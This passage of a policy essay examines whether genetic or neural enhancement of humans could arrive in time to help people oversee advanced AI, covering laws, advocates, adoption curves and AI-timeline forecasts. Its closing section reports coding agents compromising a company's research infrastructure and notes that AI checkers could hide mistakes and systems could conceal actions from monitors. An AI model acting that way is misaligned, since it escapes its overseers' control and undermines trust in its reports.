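| United States | 182,187 | Yes |
| Russia | 157,132 | Perhaps, for disease |
| United Kingdom | 68,341 | No |
| China | 1,121,510 | Probably not |
| Japan | 455,499 | Probably not |
| Spain, France, Germany, Italy and Australia | 518,401 together | Probably not |

About 86% of these cycles took place in countries that forbid polygenic screening or probably do, and 7% took place in the United States. The 86% figure is uncertain because only Britain has ruled on the question, and Ishii inferred the other answers from general limits on embryo testing. Japan's limits come from a professional society, not a statute. Such rules can loosen, as they did in Germany and Italy, which once banned all genetic testing of embryos and now allow it for serious genetic disease.

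American professional societies can only advise. Thompson cites the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which concluded in January 2026 that clinics should not use polygenic screening outside research, yet companies still sell it. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to regulate tests that laboratories design and run themselves, which could have covered embryo tests, but a court struck it down and the FDA rescinded it. Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) warns companies that they could still face action from state laboratory regulators, the Federal Trade Commission and private plaintiffs. A company that exaggerates the IQ gains it offers is therefore most likely to be challenged for false advertising.

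### Editing embryos

In a 2020 survey of national policies, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and none that expressly permitted it. China tightened its law after He Jiankui's experiment, and since 2021 anyone who implants an edited embryo there can go to prison for up to seven years. South Africa's 2024 research ethics guidelines appeared to allow heritable editing, but critics say a statute forbids it. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* (Thaldar, Soni and colleagues, 2025) examines the dispute.

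The United States blocks clinical trials of heritable embryo editing through a clause in its annual budget. Before testing a new drug or gene therapy in people, a company has to apply to the FDA, and it may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. Under Section 734 of the 2026 budget, the FDA may not spend money even on acknowledging an application for research that deliberately gives a human embryo a heritable genetic change (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025). The law treats any such application as never received, so the trial cannot begin. If Congress had only cut off the money for reviewing these applications, trials could have started by default. The clause became law on 12 November 2025 as part of *Public Law 119-37* (U.S. Congress, 2025).

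Congress first passed the clause in December 2015 and has to renew it with each budget. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, and the full committee put it back. The House included it again in the 2027 bill it passed on 4 June 2026 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). Supporters of embryo editing therefore need Congress only to leave the clause out, not to vote to legalise editing. The FDA could then consider applications, but would still have to find the research safe enough.

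Some companies hope the law against making gene-edited babies will change. NPR (2025) reported that observers thought the rules might change because the Trump administration favoured deregulation and IVF. Cathy Tie had just announced the first company openly planning to edit embryos that would become babies. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Tie's newer company, Origin Genomics, argues it may be time to reconsider the ban.

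Even relatively permissive experts have not endorsed editing for intelligence. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the US National Academies' 2017 report *Human Genome Editing* suggested that countries might one day allow heritable editing for certain serious diseases. Benson-Tilsen's plan would need a much larger change in the law.

### Brain data and implants at work

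Recent rules on neurotechnology mostly protect users rather than restrict what they can buy. UNESCO's recommendation says workplace use should be voluntary and advises against non-medical use by children and young people, whose brains are still developing. The recommendation does not bind governments, but they can write it into law.

Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2025. California's law covers signals from nerves anywhere in the body, while Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system, so a wristband that reads nerve signals at the wrist may fall under California's law but not Connecticut's. The Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of the mind, supported several of these laws. The laws could slightly increase public acceptance of enhancement, since many of Pew's respondents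 feared hackers.

Wisconsin banned compulsory microchip implants in 2006, and about a dozen states have since passed similar laws. In 2026, Washington State's legislature considered a bill that would also stop employers from asking workers to have one. Legislators were mostly thinking of identification chips under the skin, and some of the laws define a microchip so narrowly that a brain implant might not count. None of these laws would stop an employer from promoting workers who chose to have an implant. The laws weaken the investors' expectation that people might feel compelled to augment their brains, at least where the compulsion is an explicit order.

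### Opponents of embryo selection and editing

Organised campaigns concentrate on embryos, perhaps because companies already sell embryo screening and the person it affects most cannot consent.

The main objection for many religious conservatives is the one Brown raised, that embryos are discarded. The Catholic Church rejects IVF altogether. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, published *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025), which argues that an embryo is already a person. Waters and colleagues call screening "consumer eugenics" because it treats embryos as products, and they worry about children who grow up knowing that their parents chose them to fulfil a plan.

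Waters and colleagues want Congress to ban the advertising and sale of tests that rank embryos by non-medical traits, prohibit destroying embryos because of predicted intelligence or eye colour, and make the budget clause on heritable editing permanent. Texas Republicans hope to go further and ban IVF itself in 2027, Seamon (2026) reported in *Texas GOP Hopes to Ban IVF, Surrogacy in Next Year’s Legislative Session*. That campaign would be much harder to win because most Americans accept IVF.

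Disability advocates object to the idea that a life with a disability should be prevented. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Designer Babies* (2024) sets out their argument that much of the hardship of disability comes from discrimination, and that people without disabilities underestimate how good disabled people's lives are. They mainly object to screening for disease and disability, not for intelligence.

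Secular critics of eugenics worry about pressure and inequality. Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, does not object to testing for a known lethal mutation, but fears that advertising will make parents who decline other tests look negligent. He quotes a commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour* arguing that "leaving PGT-P to the market is not a neutral policy choice". Fabo (2026), in *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics*, makes a similar case from the left.

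These groups could vote for the same ban, but different things would change their minds. Proof that polygenic screening worked would remove one of the HFEA's main objections, but would probably worry the critics of inequality more. It would make no difference to Waters and colleagues, who consider screening wrong even if it were perfectly accurate. A ban on heritable editing that rests only on safety would lose its justification once the technique was safe. A 2026 Guardian editorial, summarised by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), an American campaign group, noted that most bans rest on safety and urged governments to rely on ethical reasons as well.

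### Supporters of parental choice

Noor Siddiqui, who founded the screening company Orchid, describes her mother gradually going blind and the unfairness of a "genetic lottery". She compares choosing an embryo to the care parents take in planning a nursery or a preschool. Delian Asparouhov, whose venture capital firm invested in Nucleus, has said that people already use a form of eugenics when they choose a spouse. Waters and colleagues, who quote both, reply that spouses are adults who choose each other, while an embryo has no say.

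Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, predicts in an article by Martschenko and Trejo (2026) that people would want a tool that tripled their child's chance of admission to MIT. That effect is much larger than any current score could deliver. The Economist has also endorsed screening, on the grounds that parents only want to give their children the best chance, according to *Against Designer-ish Babies* (Pelliccioni, 2026), a reply written for the anti-abortion group Rehumanize International.

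Some bioethicists go beyond defending a right to choose. Julian Savulescu, who worked on the Singaporean survey, holds that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life. Haining and colleagues call this the principle of procreative beneficence. It does not imply that the state should make parents do so. Because current scores offer a small expected gain in IQ, the principle gives parents only a weak reason to choose one embryo over another.

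British supporters of legalisation make a more limited case. In Progress Educational Trust's *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK*, a specialist from the fertility clinic Avenues opposes selecting for intelligence but wants to allow screening for disease, with compulsory counselling. The specialist argues that parents who are allowed to screen for a single gene that raises cancer risk should also be able to screen for many genes that do the same.

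### Whether bans stop people

Bans seem to reduce use without ending it, and they work best on methods that need many skilled people.

Patients can easily get polygenic screening from another country because the embryo can stay where it is. Two patients at Avenues obtained their embryos' raw genetic data from the laboratory that had tested for missing or extra chromosomes, then sent the data to an American company for scoring. The Avenues specialist writes that data protection law entitled the patients to the data. Thompson disagrees, and says that a British clinician who knowingly transfers an embryo chosen this way breaks the law. Enforcement would be difficult because clinics routinely ask patients which embryo they prefer, and patients need not give a reason. Ball also doubts that the rules would stop determined parents.

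Americans use the same method to get predictions that their testing company does not sell. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how couples could have Genomic Prediction, which reports only on health, test their embryos and then send the data to Nucleus for an IQ prediction. A ban on selling IQ reports would therefore achieve little unless it also covered companies that only analyse data.

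Two patients at one clinic are evidence that people can evade the ban, but not that many do. The cost and the need to find a foreign company must put off most couples. A few hundred wealthy families travelling abroad would not produce the 10,000 children in Benson-Tilsen's example.

Once a drug is on sale, its approved purpose also hardly limits what doctors prescribe it for. Peñaloza and colleagues found in 2013 that the number of American patients prescribed modafinil had risen almost tenfold between 2002 and 2009, and that 89% had no diagnosis for which the FDA had approved it. Many of those patients had illnesses such as depression or multiple sclerosis, so this is not a count of healthy users. Off-label use of implants would probably spread much more slowly, since each one requires a surgeon, an operating theatre and the maker's continuing support.

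Bans on heritable editing have held up best. He Jiankui broke Chinese guidelines, and Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* notes that he and two collaborators forged ethics documents. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment since he went to prison. *Build-A-Baby* also reports that the start-up Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, though the company told NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies* that it is doing only preclinical research.

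Mitochondrial replacement, an earlier technique, suggests how such work could move. It combines the parents' DNA with a donor's mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own. In 2015 the New York doctor John Zhang prepared an embryo this way in the United States and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, outside the FDA's jurisdiction. A boy was born in 2016, and the FDA later warned Zhang not to market the technique. Britain legalised it in 2015, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born using it. The legal British route also came with a regulator, published results and follow-up of the children.

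### What a government programme would need

A government could not avoid these rules by recruiting a few thousand volunteers. In the United States, a trial of an implant in healthy researchers or soldiers would need permission from the FDA and approval from an ethics board. The best argument for the trial would be the importance of the knowledge it could produce, because the volunteers would be taking a large risk for an unproven benefit.

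Federal law also forbids the Defense Department to spend research money on experiments on people without their informed consent. Consent is harder to secure in the armed forces, where refusing a superior can damage a career, so the department's rules bar officers from influencing their subordinates' decisions about taking part in research. In 2004 a federal judge stopped the Pentagon's compulsory anthrax vaccinations because the FDA had not properly approved the vaccine for that use. The president can waive the consent requirement for some unapproved medical products on national security grounds, but a planned research programme would be unlikely to qualify.

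Military practice has so far favoured reversible methods. The US Air Force has allowed some aircrew to take dexamphetamine or modafinil on long missions. In 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to develop brain-computer interfaces that able-bodied service members could use without surgery. France's military ethics committee approved research on implants for soldiers in 2020, but ruled out genetic enhancement and anything that would prevent a return to civilian life.

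An implant programme would have to plan for volunteers who leave, because they would still have electrodes in their brains and American law does not generally require a trial's sponsor to pay for care after the trial ends. Congress could budget for lifelong treatment, removal of the implants and compensation. It would have to drop Section 734 before using the same programme to edit embryos. Nearly every group that now campaigns against the companies would unite against a state scheme to select embryos for intelligence.

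## Whether acceptance could come in time

Congress could drop its clause on embryo editing next year, and public opinion of implants could soften over the next ten. Neither change would help unless enhanced people were at work before AI had moved beyond their control. Each route therefore has an arrival date, which is the sum of four waits:

arrival date = today + years to a working product + years to get permission + years to spread + years before users can do the work

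A working product here is one that clearly raises a healthy person's mental ability. The table gives a low and a high value for each wait, counting from the start of 2027. The whole-public and small-group columns assume an implant, and the next-generation column assumes that laboratories edit or build a genome.

| Wait, in years | Whole public | Small group | Next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working product | 5 to 20 | 5 to 20 | 5 to 20 |
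| Trials and permission | 3 to 8 | 2 to 6 | 3 to 15 |
| Spread to enough users | 10 to 46 | 1 to 4 | 2 to 10 |
| Time before users can do the work | 1 to 2 | 1 to 5 | 21 to 26 |
| Total | 19 to 76 | 9 to 35 | 31 to 71 |
| Arrival date | 2046 to 2103 | 2036 to 2062 | 2058 to 2098 |

These are rough assumptions. Musk and his partners founded Neuralink in 2016, and ten years later it is testing a device that moves a cursor, so developing one that makes healthy people think better within five years would be very quick. Twenty years is closer to what Benson-Tilsen expects for adult methods. In his *FAQ* on whether AI will arrive too soon for his plan, he argues that each experiment on an adult brain would take months or years and that researchers would need many in a row. He is more hopeful about genomes, because living people's DNA already shows which variants are associated with intelligence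 and biologists can test most of the missing steps in animals.

A company needs approval for sale before it can sell implants to the public, but a programme for a few thousand volunteers needs only permission for a trial. The time needed to get permission varies most for embryo editing, because Congress has to act first and regulators would probably want to follow the first children for years. After that, this route would still take a pregnancy plus 20 to 25 years for the children to grow up and study.

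Parents can skip the first two waits by choosing among embryos using the scores already on sale. A child conceived in the middle of 2028 would be born in early 2029 and turn 25 in 2054. But the expected gain is one to four IQ points, so this would produce slightly more very able adults by 2054, not the people Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

The earliest dates assume that all four stages go quickly. If each stage had a one in ten chance of matching its low estimate, and the stages were independent, the chance of all four doing so would be one in 10,000. The odds of meeting the earliest dates are better than that, because a very quick stage could make up for a slow one and some stages could overlap, but they are still poor.

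Public acceptance matters much more to the whole-public total, where spread takes up more than half, than to the small-group total, where it takes up about a tenth. For the next generation, the longest wait is for children to grow up, which public acceptance cannot shorten.

### How fast an implant could spread

Successful products tend to spread along an S-shaped curve. Sales start slowly because few people know an owner, speed up as owners become common, and level off once most of the people who will ever want the product have it. The usual formula is

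share = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The ceiling is the largest share of the population that ever adopts the product, t is the year, t₀ is the year when uptake reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the speed of adoption. Uptake is at 10% of the ceiling when e^(−k(t − t₀)) equals 9, because 1 ÷ (1 + 9) is 0.1. That happens 2.2/k years before t₀. The curve is symmetric, so uptake reaches 90% of the ceiling 2.2/k years after t₀, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/k years.

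If the ceiling for an implant is 20% of American adults, the share who told Pew they would want one, the climb in adoption runs from 2% of adults, about five million people, to 18%, about 48 million. Based on how willingness has turned into uptake in past cases, the ceiling could be anywhere from about 5% to 40%.

The speed of adoption is harder to guess. Use of weight-loss injections more than doubled in about 18 months. If those drugs also levelled off at 20% of adults, k would be about 0.9. The table compares that pace with two slower ones, starting from the first 50,000 users.

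| k | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Years from 50,000 users to 90% of the ceiling | Operations in the busiest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 10 | 12 million |
| 0.4 | 11 | 23 | 5.3 million |
| 0.2 | 22 | 46 | 2.7 million |

American surgeons did about 1.4 million laser eye operations in the busiest year, and each took minutes. As the last column shows, even the slowest curve here would need nearly twice as many brain operations in its busiest year. At a constant 1.4 million operations a year, 48 million implants would take 34 years, which would move the whole-public route's earliest date from 2046 to 2070. Only a device that needs no operation could spread as fast as a weight-loss drug.

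Four in five adults would still have no implant in 2070 or at any later date unless a much safer device, a widespread fear of being left behind, or some other change raised the ceiling on adoption.

### What the AI dates measure

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend held, the horizon would be about seven working weeks by late 2027 and more than a working year by late 2028.

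The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A large systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at this rate of growth that would shift any projected date by only about four months.

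The time horizon covers mostly software tasks whose results a computer can check, so it is a much weaker guide to judgement, which overseers would need most. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR now rates newer models' test designs borderline above its bar, up from clearly below it a year ago.

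OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a nearer date, March 2028, as the company's goal for building an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. OpenAI says it has already reached its earlier goal of a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A supervised researcher is well short of a system that nobody can control, but once it exists, AI would be doing much of the work that enhanced people are supposed to do.

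The Forecasting Research Institute asked about something much broader in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its expert panel forecast when most of its members would agree that a commercial AI system could beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, said 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050.

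There are reasons to think 2050 is too late. In the same survey, which ran in April and May 2026, the median expert expected that a model would first succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks in 2030. A model had already reached three hours by 8 May, and at METR's doubling rate eight hours would follow in about five months. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months took six to 18. In September 2026, OpenAI had 18 months left to meet its target for an automated researcher. If that also took one to three times as long as promised, the researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031.

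The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that by some point in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a lab would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had put even odds on the research milestone coming before 2029. They moved to earlier dates mainly because of an uncertain estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times.

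All three enhancement routes would be at least eight years late if Lifland and colleagues are right. If the median expert is right, a small group could be ready in time, but children conceived in 2028 would turn 25 four years too late.

### The argument over timing

Benson-Tilsen accepts that reprogenetics would be almost useless if dangerous AGI came within 15 years. By AGI he means a system that learns and reasons for itself and could take over the world soon after its creation, which is a different milestone from the panel's. He thinks no one should be confident that it will come that soon. In his view, current models got most of their skills by copying what people had already worked out, still learn far less efficiently than people, and produce few good new concepts. He also expects AI to do little for the most important research, because writing code was never what held it back.

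He assumes a fixed chance that AGI arrives in any given year to show how much time this leaves. At 5% a year, the median wait is just under 14 years, and at 10% it is under seven. The same rates give the odds that each route is ready before AGI in the best case, where it meets its earliest date.

| Route | Earliest date | Chance AGI has not arrived, at 5% a year | At 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
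| Small group | 2036 | 63% | 39% |
| Whole public, without surgery | 2046 | 38% | 14% |
| Next generation, embryo selection now | 2054 | 25% | 6% |
| Next generation, edited or built genomes | 2058 | 20% | 4% |

He concludes that speeding things up still helps, because if enhanced people could make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50, they would prevent any catastrophe in the decade between. The chance of AGI arriving in that decade is 5% at the lower rate and about 1% at the higher one, and he thinks reducing extinction risk by even one percentage point would be very valuable. He adds that so few people work on enhancement that each new person would contribute more than another AI safety researcher would.

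Benson-Tilsen made the same case in *New cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and one commenter was only partly persuaded. The commenter wrote that someone born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years, so the argument is much weaker if AI timelines are short. The commenter would rather work on alignment directly, then use a safe superintelligence to develop enhancement quickly. Benson-Tilsen's answer in the *FAQ* is that alignment is too hard for today's researchers to solve in 15 years or even 50, so he wants more capable researchers.

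The commenter's objection weakens the calculation less than it seems to. A constant yearly chance is a poor match for forecasts like that of Lifland and colleagues, who put much of the danger in the next year or two. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AGI arrives within three years, and a 5% chance in each year after that. Finishing in year 40 instead of year 50 then raises the chance of finishing before AGI by 2.4 percentage points, about half the gain at a steady 5%. Some benefit remains because it comes entirely from futures in which AGI arrives late. But people would also have the most time to find another answer in those futures, and the calculation depends on the assumption that enhancement would certainly make the world safe.

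### What a pause would have to cover

Benson-Tilsen's stronger argument is about how to use a halt to AI development, which he considers the top priority. A pause only delays the danger unless someone uses it to find a lasting solution, and he suggests that more capable researchers could find one. He reckons that having them a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

At that exchange rate, if voters and regulators took three years to permit heritable editing instead of 15, that would gain as much time as extending an AI pause by 12 years.

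But the pause would have to be very long. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A small group of enhanced adults could be ready by then if nearly everything went well. For edited children to be ready, the pause would have to last until at least 2058, nearly three times as long, and governments would have to keep the agreement through many changes of leadership.

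In August 2026, OpenAI limited its most capable model to high-security environments. According to the company's records, the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59% within a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A pause on one kind of system might therefore speed up work on the next most capable kind.

### Whether AI could speed up the biology

*Biological superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that AI more capable than GPT-4 but short of AGI could speed up the science of enhancing people. A commenter replied that altering embryos would probably still take too long, and that altering adults would be harder and have a smaller effect.

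AI could plausibly shorten the first of the four waits, by designing proteins for gene therapy or improving the software that reads brain signals. If it made development five times as fast, the small-group route would arrive between 2032 and 2046 instead of between 2036 and 2062. The next-generation route would still arrive between 2054 and 2082, because most of its waiting is for children to grow up. Even with AI, it would take at least ten years to show that an implant is safe after ten years.

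The same tools also speed up AI research, probably more than they speed up biology. A programmer's experiment may finish overnight, while a change to a brain may take months to show an effect. Faster biology would help the small group catch up only if something slowed AI development.

### Finding a few thousand volunteers

The small-group route depends least on what most people want for themselves, since even a tenth of the Americans who wanted a brain chip would be about five million people. Limited surgical capacity could delay this route for longer than public reluctance. Implanting 5,000 people would take more than 200 years at Neuralink's fastest pace so far, but three months at the pace it has told investors to expect by 2031.

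Volunteers who can do the work would be hard to find. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* implies that about 3,000 people work on AI safety. If they were as willing as the American public, 600 would want an implant. If they then followed through as rarely as people at risk of Huntington's disease did with the genetic test, about 165 would get one. A programme that needed thousands would have to recruit able people from other fields and train them, which is why the table allows up to five years for the last wait.

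For these volunteers, safety and evidence matter more than advertising. A researcher whose work depends on thinking well has more to lose from a brain haemorrhage than most people, and no implant has yet been shown to offer them any benefit in return. Regulators would also have to permit the trial, so a programme with enough volunteers might still never begin.

### Using AI instead of changing the body

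Most people who want to keep pace with AI can simply use it. Pew found that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT by mid-2023 and 34% by early 2025, little more than two years after its release, while laser eye surgery took 23 years to reach 4%. A chatbot is free to try, and users can turn it off at any time, as Pew's respondents wanted to be able to do with a brain chip.

Heavy users go much further. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software by themselves. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices, and agents across the research organisation did 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. These researchers build the product and do not pay for it, so their use shows how quickly habits can change, but it is not typical of offices.

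Agents weaken the case for a faster connection to the brain. Typing a 200-word instruction takes about five minutes. If an agent then does a job that would take a skilled person 27 hours, an implant that sent the instruction instantly would save five minutes, or 0.3% of those 27 hours. The saving is larger for someone directing many agents at once, as a growing number of OpenAI's researchers do, and Conduit imagines this kind of customer for its headband. But such a person spends much of the day reading and judging what the agents produce, which the headband would not speed up.

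AI tools could also create demand for enhancement if people felt that relying on them was dulling their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 39% of the public expect AI to make people worse at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, and 37% expect it to make them better. Among experts, 58% expect an improvement. Someone worried about losing their judgement could buy an enhancement, but using the tool less would be cheaper and safer. On balance, AI tools probably reduce demand for enhancement, at least while employers reward people for directing AI well.

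It is less clear whether they preserve oversight. People still decide what OpenAI's agents work on, and people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An overseer can ask one AI system to check another, which lets an ordinary person review more. This fails if the checking system makes the same mistakes or hides them, and OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

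In July 2026 the company discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused some training for two weeks. To take these steps, people had to find out what had happened, but they did not have to be cleverer than the agents. Finding out will get harder if systems become better at concealing their actions. An enhanced overseer might notice more, but only if the enhancement improved judgement, which most of Pew's respondents did not expect brain chips to do.
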